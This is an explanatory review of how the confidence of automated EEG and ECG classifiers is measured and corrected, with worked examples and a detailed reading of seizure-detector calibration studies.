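# Calibrated confidence in automated EEG and ECG classification for clinical use

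## What a classifier's confidence means and how calibration is measured

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's through electrodes on the skin. Both produce more signal than specialists have time to read, and software called a classifier now does part of the reading. It divides the recording into short segments and gives each one a label, such as "seizure" or "atrial fibrillation", usually with a probability. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the proportion of labels that are correct. For example, 80% of the labels given a probability of 80% should be correct.

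Seizure detectors analyze EEGs that last from minutes to days. In *Calibration Methods for Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, Borovac, Agustsson and colleagues built a detector that estimates the probability that each 16-second segment contains a seizure. Seizures filled less than 10% of the recording time in both of their data sets, one from adults and one from newborns, so an expert reviewing every segment would mostly see EEG without seizures. Borovac and colleagues want the software to flag only its uncertain labels for expert review.

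In sleep staging, a classifier labels each 30-second epoch of a night's recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep, and a sleep specialist uses the resulting chart in diagnosis. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) reports that a neurologist takes about two hours to score one night by hand.

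Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a common irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often goes undiagnosed. Detectors look for it in ECGs or, in watches and rings, in an optical pulse signal called the photoplethysmogram. Some apply rules to features such as the intervals between beats. Others learn from recordings that a clinical expert has labelled, as *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) explains. A clinician then has to judge whether the detector's label is reliable enough to support a diagnosis.

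De Jong and colleagues distinguish two uses of a classifier's probability. If the software shows the probability to a clinician beside the label, it has to match how often such labels are correct. If the software uses it only to choose which segments a human reviews, it mainly has to separate reliable labels from unreliable ones, and its exact value matters less.

### From raw scores to a confidence

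Most of these classifiers are neural networks. The last layer of the network produces one raw score (a "logit") for each class, and a raw score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. If a seizure detector gives a segment a score of 5 for "seizure" and 1 for "no seizure", the exponentials are 148.4 and 2.7, and the probability of "seizure" is 148.4 divided by their sum, or 0.98. Scores of 105 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters. The label is the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability, so it is at least 0.5 with two classes and at least 0.2 with five sleep stages.

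The softmax function guarantees only that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Whether predictions scored 0.98 are correct 98 times in 100 depends on how the network was trained and on whether the new recordings resemble its training data.

### What calibration is, and three things it is not

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

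P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Y is the true label, Ŷ is the label that the network chose and P̂ is its confidence. In words: collect all the segments with confidence p, and the share with a correct label should be p. The "true" label is in practice the one that human experts gave, which is a real complication for EEG, where experts often disagree.

Calibration is different from accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate (how common the condition is) is perfectly calibrated. If 5% of the segments in a recording contain a seizure, a program that outputs "no seizure, 0.95" for every segment is calibrated and 95% accurate but never detects a seizure.

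Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank cases of a condition above the others. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, however inaccurate the resulting probabilities are.

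In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find patients whose hearts pump weakly. They tested it on 4,092 patients at three hospital sites that had supplied no training data, and 8.72% of these patients had the condition. The AUROC was 0.878, so the model ranked patients well, but its average predicted probability was 28.4%, more than three times the actual rate. A simple correction, fitted on a separate group of patients, lowered the test group's average prediction to 8.6% and left the AUROC at 0.878. With the decision threshold adjusted to match, the model flagged the same patients as before.

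So the two versions rank everyone identically, but only one gives probabilities that a doctor could repeat to a patient. Ozek and colleagues trace the inflated risks to their training method, which showed the network the rare condition more often than it occurs and gave those cases extra weight. Seizure detectors commonly learn the same way. Borovac and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on batches with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure segments.

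The third distinction is between calibration and uncertainty about a single case. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that calibration is a property of groups. A single label is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is always off by 0.3 or 0.7, but ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated as a group if seven are correct. This is a difficulty in medicine because, as Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, a diagnosis often relies on one or a few measurements, while most metrics assess a whole population of them. Their study compared eight uncertainty quantification techniques on tasks that included AF detection from pulse signals.

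A classification can also be uncertain for more than one reason. The signal may be too noisy or ambiguous for anyone to read, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the patient or the equipment differs from everything in the model's training data. De Jong and colleagues write that softmax probabilities capture only aleatoric uncertainty and are too high when epistemic uncertainty is present. They add that current methods cannot reliably tell the two apart in classification, which makes it hard to use the type of uncertainty to decide whether a case needs a new recording or a second opinion.

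### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration on real data, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the share of correct labels. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The plain diagram can mislead because it does not show how many segments each bin holds. Most of a modern network's predictions tend to fall in the top few bins, so a large gap at 0.6 may affect very few segments.

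Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in that bin, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Here is the sum for an invented test of 1,000 EEG segments.

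| Segments in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all segments | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.056. The middle bin has the largest gap, but the top bin contributes most of the ECE because it contains most of the segments. The top bin also deserves the most clinical attention, because it has 56 wrong labels (7% of 800) where the stated confidence implies 16, and a busy reader is least likely to check them.

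### Scores that judge each prediction

ECE needs bins. Two older measures do without them, by comparing each probability directly with the outcome. For a yes-or-no question such as "does this segment contain a seizure?", the Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of a seizure and yᵢ is 1 if there was one and 0 if not. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

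NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(true class of segment i)

Some papers report the sum instead of the average. Lower is better for both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), but NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A false "seizure" prediction at 0.80 confidence scores 0.64 on Brier and 1.61 on NLL, and at 0.98 it scores 0.96 and 3.91. The Brier score for one prediction can never exceed 1, while NLL grows without limit as confidence in a wrong label approaches certainty.

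Both are "proper" scores because a model scores best, on average, by giving the true probabilities. Predicting the base rate for every patient, which gives a perfect ECE, therefore gives only a mediocre score here. But both scores mix calibration with discrimination, so a fall in either score does not by itself show which one improved. In the heart-pump study, correction did not change the ranking of patients, so better calibration accounts for the whole fall in the Brier score, from 0.121 to 0.061. Before correction, the model had a good AUROC but a worse Brier score than the 0.080 (0.0872 × 0.9128) obtained by giving every patient the same probability of 8.72%.

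### What ECE hides

The best-known problem with ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions sorted into five bins, and 0.18 for the same predictions in ten bins. One prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.70, which is on the edge between two of the ten bins, and placing it in the upper bin instead of the lower one raises the ECE to 0.24. ECE varies less on real test sets, which are larger, but researchers have not agreed on a standard way to choose bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and Borovac and colleagues used five between 0.5 and 1.0. Others put equal numbers of predictions into each bin, which tends to reduce the bias. ECEs from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable. More data or a better estimator will not fully solve this, because no method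 can consistently estimate the squared form of the error without assumptions about the classifier (*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, 2026).

Bins can also hide errors that point in opposite directions. If 90% of the 150 labels in the table's middle row were correct, the gap would still be 0.10, now from underconfidence, and the ECE would still be 0.056. Pooling all the segments into one bin would lower the ECE to 0.026, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel.

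Rare classes nearly vanish from the total. If a detector labels 20 segments out of 1,000 as seizures with 0.9 confidence and only 10 are, the probability is badly wrong for the one label that triggers treatment, and this adds 0.008 to the ECE. Class-wise calibration error is the usual answer. For each class k, it sorts the segments by the probability assigned to k, whether or not k was the winning label, and compares that probability with how often k was true. *Socrates Loss* (2026) gives the formula as

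CW-ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₘ,ₖ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ,ₖ) − conf(Bₘ,ₖ)|

with K classes, and with acc and conf now referring to class k alone. The averaging gives each class an equal voice, although the empty stretches of a long recording still dominate each class's own sum. Looking at classes separately can change the verdict. In models that classify patients' clinical conditions, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a much higher calibration error for the positive class (condition present) than for the negative class, whatever the number of bins.

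Borovac and colleagues use another version, a modified static calibration error. They split the segments by the expert's label, compute one ECE for the true seizure segments and one for the rest, and average the two. This keeps the non-seizure majority from dominating the result, but it can give a perfectly calibrated detector a large error. Suppose such a detector gives 1,000 segments a seizure probability of 0.3 and another 100 segments a probability of 0.7. Its confidence is 0.7 in all 1,100 labels, and 770 of them, exactly 70%, are correct. The recording contains 370 seizure segments (300 plus 70), and the detector labels only 70 of those correctly, or 19%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy among seizure segments is 0.51. Error figures that group segments by their true class therefore partly measure missed seizures.

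Calibration errors can cancel out between subgroups of patients, just as they can between bins. Suppose labels at 0.8 confidence are right 90% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another of the same size. The pooled accuracy is 80%, which matches the stated confidence even though that confidence is wrong for both hospitals. Lane describes a modified reliability diagram that exposes this problem by splitting each bin into groups, but it is uncommon and requires data about the cases as well as the model's outputs.

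### How the main corrections work

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In the example above, the score difference of 4 gave a confidence of 0.98. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88. A temperature below 1 increases the difference and raises the confidence. To choose T, developers try different values on labelled recordings that the network has not trained on and keep the one with the lowest NLL. The fit takes a fraction of a second.

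Because every score shrinks by the same factor, the highest-scoring class stays the same and accuracy cannot change. With two classes, the ranking of segments by confidence also stays the same. A rule that sends the least confident fifth of segments to a human reader would therefore pick the same segments before and after scaling, but a rule with a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.9 would not.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cannot correct a two-class model whose probabilities are all too high, because a probability of 0.5 remains 0.5 at every temperature. The heart-pump model had this fault, so Ozek and colleagues used Platt scaling, which multiplies the raw score by one fitted number and adds a second. Their raw model needed a shift of about −2 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a predicted probability of 50% into roughly 12%. Such shifts also arise when the base rate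 differs between the training data and the clinic.

Isotonic regression corrects probabilities without assuming a particular formula. It sorts the held-out predictions by probability and fits a step function that never decreases and is as close as possible to the actual outcomes. If segments with raw probabilities between 0.90 and 0.97 turn out to be seizures 75% of the time, the function can map that whole range to 0.75. Isotonic regression can therefore correct errors that vary across the probability range, including the uniform shift that temperature scaling cannot fix. It needs more data, because each step is estimated only from the cases that fall within it. It also gives every segment on a step the same probability, even if the network had scored them differently.

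Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout change how a classifier computes its probability. To build an ensemble, Borovac and colleagues trained ten copies of their seizure detector on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged the ten probabilities. The copies' probabilities tend to be close together on clear segments and spread out on unclear ones. If seven copies give 0.99 for a seizure and three give 0.10, the average is 0.72, which is less certain than the output of any single copy.

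Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same segment through the network several times, and average the slightly different outputs. Borovac and colleagues averaged 10 runs and got similar results with more runs. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) used 50 runs with half of the units switched off each time. Both averaging methods multiply the computation per segment, and unlike temperature scaling, they can change labels as well as confidences. Conformal prediction is a separate approach that outputs a set of possible labels instead of one probability.

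Bench and colleagues found that the best method depended on the task, the metric, and whether they assessed reliability across the whole test set or within small groups of cases.

### Are modern networks overconfident?

Research from 2005 found that small neural networks produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. The belief that modern networks are poorly calibrated comes mainly from Guo and colleagues. In 2017 they tested much larger networks on standard sets of images and documents, and most had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older, less accurate five-layer network. Temperature scaling reduced the 16.5% to 1.3%, and on the image tasks it generally worked better than more elaborate corrections.

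Their explanation starts from the training objective, NLL. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower its NLL further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities, as measured by NLL, got worse. Deeper and wider networks tended to have higher calibration error, as did those trained with weaker regularization (the penalties that keep a network's weights small), though the team did not claim to have shown causation.

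Later image models did not follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found several recent families both highly accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that more recent networks were underconfident on images like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. On images with severe artificial damage, however, temperature scaling made another model's calibration worse.

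Medical image classifiers also vary in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical cell samples, the fitted temperatures were below 1, which means that the networks were underconfident. *CalibCause* (2026), a study of retinal photographs, reports that every uncorrected model was overconfident, with ECE between 0.17 and 0.27.

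*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, shows that ECE alone can make temperature scaling look more successful than it is. The networks were underconfident after training with label smoothing, which replaces fully certain targets with softened ones. The researchers fitted the temperatures on validation scans that the models classified with 98–99% accuracy, then applied them to a harder test set. ECE improved in eight of nine runs, but the Brier score and NLL stayed level or got slightly worse because the correction had sharpened the probabilities too much.

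For EEG, the architecture and training of the model seem to matter more than its date. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (Zhou and Roy, 2026) tested two "foundation models", networks that first learn from large collections of unlabelled EEG and then adapt to a task. The task, identifying which movement a person was imagining, was not clinical, and the main data set had only nine people. With their pretrained layers left unchanged, the foundation models were strongly overconfident and needed average temperatures of 3.5 to 9.5. A conventional network tuned for the task needed almost no correction, with a temperature of about 1.03. After scaling, one of the foundation models had an ECE of 0.103 to 0.124, which means its confidence was still off by more than ten percentage points on average. The conventional networks were in the same range.

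## Seizure detectors for adults and newborns

Borovac and colleagues at the University of Iceland compared four ways of correcting the confidence of a seizure detector. This earlier study follows up a conference paper from December 2022, and its network is tiny by current standards, with 29,964 adjustable parameters. But it covers adults and newborns with the same method, and it reports enough measures to show where a low calibration error is misleading.

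### A detector that is nearly always certain

The adult recordings came from Temple University Hospital's public EEG collection. The team trained on 297 patients, tuned on 41 and tested on another 41. The newborn set, also public, holds 79 recordings that average about an hour and a half, each labelled by three experts. It was too small to set aside a test group, so the team trained the detector repeatedly, each time leaving out a different baby to test on. The newborn detector reused the settings chosen for adults.

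The network reads 16-second segments, extracts features from each EEG channel separately and combines them into one score for "seizure" and one for "no seizure".

Seizures are rare, and the team compensated in two ways. They cut the seizure periods into overlapping segments, starting a new one every 4 seconds instead of every 16. They also filled each training batch with 128 seizure segments and 128 others, so half of the segments in each batch were seizures.

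Before correction, the detectors assigned more than 83% of segments a confidence above 0.9. Most wrong labels, like the correct ones, had a confidence close to 1. When confidence is this uniform, ECE is little more than the error rate. For example, a detector that assigns 99% confidence to every label and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 9 percentage points. The uncorrected adult detector had an ECE of 1.61% and the newborn detector 8.76%. Borovac and colleagues observe that their more accurate detectors were also better calibrated, but this is almost inevitable when confidence is nearly constant. The low adult ECE does not mean that confidence separated correct labels from wrong ones.

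### Four corrections compared

Temperature scaling, a ten-network ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout work as described earlier. The other correction, mixup, changes the training data. It blends two randomly chosen training segments, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here x is the signal, y is 1 for a seizure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, mixing a seizure segment with a non-seizure one gives a signal that is 80% seizure, with a label of 0.8. Ordinary training uses only the targets 0 and 1, so a network can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident in its correct answers. With mixup, an output of 0.99 is penalized when the target is 0.8. The team drew λ from a Beta distribution with its parameter set to 0.3, which favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends stay close to one of the two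 originals.

The table gives the results. Overconfidence error counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The class-by-class error is the modified static calibration error described earlier.

| Detector | Correction | ECE | Overconfidence error | Class-by-class error | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 1.61% | 1.55% | 3.54% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Adult | Temperature scaling | 2.58% | 0.00% | 3.21% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
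| Adult | Ensemble | 0.62% | 0.03% | 2.02% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Adult | Dropout | 1.58% | 0.00% | 2.31% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Adult | Mixup | 4.05% | 0.00% | 3.65% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Newborn | None | 8.76% | 8.76% | 9.01% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Newborn | Ensemble | 4.72% | 4.72% | 5.40% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Newborn | Dropout | 4.80% | 4.80% | 5.27% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Newborn | Mixup | 1.76% | 1.51% | 7.62% | 0.11 | 0.35 |

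The ensemble is the safest choice here. It has the lowest Brier score and NLL in both groups, and it raised average sensitivity, the share of seizure segments labeled correctly, from 77.7% to 79.7% in adults and from 71.7% to 74.1% in newborns. These differences are small, and only 31 adults and 38 newborns in the tests had seizures. Sensitivity varied so much between these patients that two or three difficult cases could noticeably change the average. Even with the ensemble, the newborn detector's confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

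Temperature scaling raised the adult detector's ECE from 1.61% to 2.58% but left its Brier score and NLL unchanged. Almost all of the original error was overconfidence. After scaling, all of it was underconfidence, with labels right more often than their confidence implied. A likely reason for this overcorrection is that the team had to choose the temperature on the 41 tuning patients, and a temperature that suits one group of that size can be too high for another.

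ECE weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but overconfidence is worse in a hospital. A wrong label given with high confidence may go unchecked, whereas a correct label given with low confidence takes a reader some time to check. Borovac and colleagues prefer an underconfident detector for medical use, but say confidence in correct labels should stay near 1 so that experts do not have to read most of the recording. The ensemble and dropout met that standard better than temperature scaling and mixup, which lowered confidence in correct labels more.

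Mixup gave the newborn detector its lowest ECE, 1.76%, but the class-by-class error was 7.62%. The detector was overconfident on true seizure segments and underconfident on the rest. These two errors largely cancel when the segments are pooled in the same confidence bins, as the two hospitals' errors did in the earlier example.

The 7.62% may partly reflect missed seizures, since mixup had the lowest newborn sensitivity, at 68.9%. But mixup also did worse than the ensemble and dropout for newborns on both the Brier score and NLL, and its Brier score was slightly worse than with no correction. So the 1.76% looks good mostly because of cancellation.

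In an earlier study, *Calibration of Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms* (2022), Borovac, Runarsson and colleagues got more encouraging results with dropout. They tested nearly the same network, which gave about 93% of newborn segments and 83% of adult segments a confidence close to 1. Dropout cut the ECE from 4.9% to 1.11% for newborns and from 3.96% to 2.08% for adults. In one 56-minute newborn recording, the detector without dropout assigned high confidence to false seizures much of the time. With dropout, its high-confidence detections matched the experts' judgments. Three of the seven seizures on which all the experts agreed stood out clearly, and a reader could find two more by checking where the probability was around 0.5.

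In the later study, dropout barely changed the adult ECE. Borovac and colleagues suggest that the newer detector was already more accurate, which left less to correct. The data also differed. The 2022 newborn test used only segments on which all three experts agreed, which removes some of the hardest cases.

### What half-seizure training does to a probability

None of these corrections deals directly with the balanced training batches. A network trained on batches in which half the segments are seizures learns probabilities suited to recordings with that same proportion. Seizures are much rarer in real recordings, and Bayes' rule gives how much this changes the probabilities.

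Suppose an EEG pattern occurs in 18% of seizure segments and 2% of other segments. In a balanced training set of 1,000 segments, it appears in 90 of the 500 seizure segments and 10 of the 500 others, so a well-trained network gives segments with the pattern a seizure probability of 90/100, or 0.9. In 1,000 segments from a patient who is in seizure 5% of the time, the pattern appears in 9 of the 50 seizure segments and 19 of the 950 others, so the probability of a seizure when the pattern appears is 9/28, or 0.32.

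In general, let π be the share of seizures in training, π′ the share in use, p the network's probability and p′ the corrected one. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

p/(1 − p) = L · π/(1 − π)

where L is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often this signal occurs in seizures than outside them. The ratio belongs to the signal, so it stays the same when the mix of segments changes:

p′/(1 − p′) = L · π′/(1 − π′)

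With balanced training, π/(1 − π) is 1, so L equals the odds that the network reports, which are 9 for p = 0.9. If 5% of segments are seizures, the new odds are 9 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.474, and p′ = 0.474/1.474 = 0.32, as in the count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same rule for any number of classes. The rule multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

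The next table applies the rule to a detector that is perfectly calibrated on half-seizure data.

| Detector's seizure probability | If 17% of segments are seizures | If 6% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.91 |

For segments labeled non-seizure, the correction raises confidence. At a 5% base rate, "no seizure, 0.90" becomes "no seizure, 0.99". Balanced training therefore makes seizure labels overconfident and non-seizure labels underconfident, and temperature scaling cannot repair this kind of shift. The correction can also change the label, because at a 5% base rate a segment needs a raw seizure probability above 0.95 before a seizure is more likely than not.

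Although balanced training distorts probabilities this much, the uncorrected adult detector had an ECE of only 1.61%, probably because most of its outputs were close to 0 or 1. The bottom row of the table shows that the base-rate correction hardly changes a probability of 0.999. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) also notes that the correction may matter little when the classes are well separated. It matters most for segments in the middle of the range, which are the ones that a confidence value is supposed to help with. Dropout and mixup move more segments into that range, so a detector made less certain by such methods needs the base-rate correction more.

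The test data also hide part of the problem by overrepresenting seizures. Seizures took up 6.3% of the adult test patients' recording time but 17% of the test segments, because the overlapping segments counted seizures several times. For newborns, the paper reports that seizures made up 49% of the test segments, apparently because the test included only babies who had seizures. In the full set, seizures filled less than 10% of the time. The newborn test data were therefore almost as balanced as the training data, so base rates cannot explain the newborn detector's overconfidence in the test. The lower share of seizures on a ward would add a further error.

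The adult detector's average sensitivity was 77.7%, and it labelled 96.4% of non-seizure segments correctly. At those rates, about 82% of its seizure labels are right when 17% of segments are seizures, and about 60% when 6.3% are. Overall accuracy rises from 93% to 95% because more of the segments are non-seizures, which the detector labels correctly more often. For newborns, the share of correct seizure labels falls from 96% to 73% by the same calculation. These figures are rough because the inputs are averages over patients, but they show that expected calibration error (ECE) could be lower on a ward than in the paper even though the seizure labels deserve less trust. Borovac and colleagues say that the extra seizure segments raised their overall ECE.

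### When the correction works

The Bayes correction assumes that seizures look the same in training and in use, and that only their frequency differs. It also assumes that the network was calibrated on the balanced data. If only 75% of the network's 0.9 predictions are right on that data, the network needs to be recalibrated before the Bayes correction is applied.

The correction requires a base rate, which varies between datasets and patients. In the Temple adult data, seizures took up 4.4% of the training recordings, 2.9% of the tuning recordings and 6.3% of the test recordings. A raw probability of 0.9 is corrected to 0.21 at a base rate of 2.9%, and to 0.49 at the newborns' rate of 9.75%. Base rates differ far more between individual patients than between groups, so a detector with one fixed correction will be wrong for many patients.

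A developer could instead fit Platt scaling on held-out recordings that keep their natural share of seizures. Moving from 50% to 5% seizures shifts the log-odds by −2.94, and Platt scaling can learn such a shift from data without being given the base rate. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn against automatically using Platt scaling after undersampling, which discards part of the common class to balance the training data. They show, with algebra, simulations and a case study, that it may be appropriate if it could have calibrated the same kind of model trained on all the data. If that model's errors do not follow the curve that Platt scaling assumes, undersampling does not correct the mismatch.

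How developers balance the data also affects calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared several methods on five data sets in which the common class was 1.9 to 70 times as large as the rare one. The models were ensembles of decision trees, not EEG networks. The Bayes correction fixed the miscalibration caused by undersampling but not by SMOTE, which creates new rare-class examples by interpolating between real ones. The correction assumes that balancing changes only how often each class occurs, but SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like. Heavier oversampling of the rare class made calibration worse. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes earlier simulations with logistic regression in which rebalancing also led to strong overestimates of the rare outcome's probability.

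The problem is common in seizure detection. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a systematic review, found that random undersampling to equal numbers was the most common way to handle class imbalance. Other developers give seizure segments more weight in the training loss or generate artificial ones.

More recent systems still oversample seizures during training. *DANCE* (2026) trains on 256-second windows from data with about 20 times as much background as seizure. It gives windows with no seizure a sampling weight of 0.01 and windows that are at least one-fifth seizure a weight of 1, so each of the seizure windows is 100 times as likely to be drawn. This is a reasonable way to teach a network what seizures look like, and it becomes a problem only if someone reads the output as the probability that a patient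 is having a seizure now.

### Detectors from 2026

Newer studies agree that uncorrected confidence is unreliable, but they do not all find overconfidence.

Seoni, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated calibration–uncertainty framework for improving the reliability of deep learning models*, trained a larger network on 4-second segments from children with epilepsy. They varied the dropout rate, the share of units that dropout switches off, from 1% to 50%, and averaged ten runs at each rate. The detector was slightly overconfident at low rates and underconfident at high rates. ECE was lowest, at 0.042, with a dropout rate of 30%. In the Icelandic adult data, dropout also turned overconfidence into underconfidence, but it left ECE almost unchanged.

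Seoni and colleagues also measured how far the uncertainty of correct labels overlapped with that of wrong ones. The overlap was smallest at a dropout rate of 1%, which made that rate better than 30% for spotting mistakes. They chose 10% as a compromise, with an ECE of 0.061. More dropout brought average confidence closer to average accuracy by lowering confidence in all labels, including the correct ones. A developer who chooses settings by ECE alone can therefore end up with a detector whose uncertainty is less useful for identifying errors.

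These ECEs come from only 318 segments from two children. The researchers chose the segments so that half were seizures, and they left out everything within 30 seconds of a seizure, where labelling is hardest. The separate test set has two case numbers, but *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) notes that one of them is a later session of the same child. Seoni and colleagues also cite a combination of Bayesian inference and after-the-fact calibration that reduced NLL by 38% and the Brier score by 43% in seizure detection, a larger gain than temperature scaling alone gave in Iceland.

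Seizure detectors built from decision trees differ in calibration. In *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection*, random forest and Extra Trees, which average many independent trees, overestimated the chance of a seizure when they gave high probabilities. LightGBM and CatBoost, which build trees one after another to correct earlier errors, were underconfident in the middle of the range. XGBoost, which also builds trees in sequence, was close to calibrated. The researchers connect this with its results at the alarm threshold, where it found the most seizures while raising no false alarms.

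Results on two related tasks agree with the Icelandic newborn results. *DRU-Mixer* (2026) detects the brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures in people with epilepsy. Dropout slightly improved its ECE, from 0.039 to 0.033, as well as its Brier score and NLL. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin fell much further, from 0.75 to 0.27. Without dropout, the stated confidence was therefore almost meaningless in at least one bin, but this barely affected the ECE, presumably because few segments fell in that bin.

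*CLSP-REQA* (2026) tries to predict seizures before they begin, which is harder than detecting them. Its raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of only 0.727. Some predictions had a confidence of 0.995 even in the tenth of the data with the poorest signal quality. The paper adds a safety rule that caps confidence at 0.3 for such signals. The cap does not estimate how often the predictions are right. Isotonic regression had a slightly lower ECE but does not guarantee that confidence stays below a cap.

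There is less evidence on seizures for EEG foundation models. Zhou and Roy measured strong overconfidence in a task about imagined movement, but clinical tasks may behave differently. In some configurations, the overconfidence was so severe that the fitted temperature reached the maximum allowed value of 20 for up to four of the nine participants. A temperature of 20 would reduce a two-class confidence of 0.98 to about 0.55, leaving little usable confidence.

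Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, adapted foundation models to six diagnostic tasks, including seizure detection, and worked out one way in which an EEG model can become overconfident. Their classifier combines a summary of when something happened with a summary of where on the scalp it happened. Both come from the same recording, so they share some of the same noise. Multiplying the two as if they were independent counts the shared part twice. In a simplified model with two equally noisy summaries whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the right degree of certainty results from raising each one's contribution to the power

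α = 1/(1 + ρ)

If the errors are independent, α is 1 and nothing changes. At ρ = 0.5, α is 0.67. As the errors become identical, α approaches 0.5, and in the limit the two summaries together count as one. The same applies to a detector that pools neighbouring electrodes or overlapping segments as separate evidence, because these largely capture the same activity.

Large comparisons of foundation models mostly do not measure calibration. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), for example, scores models by how many seizures they find at a given number of false alarms per hour. It also tests them with a classifier that weights both classes equally, which shifts the probabilities as described above. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, pretrained a model on about 11,000 hours of clinical EEG and judged its seizure detection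 by balanced accuracy and two measures of ranking, which do not measure calibration either.

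## Sending uncertain seizure segments to a human reader

A hospital that uses a seizure detector has to decide which automatic labels to accept and which segments a person should read. Deferral means passing a segment to a human reader instead of accepting its automatic label. Coverage is the share of segments whose automatic labels the hospital accepts.

### When a review is worth its cost

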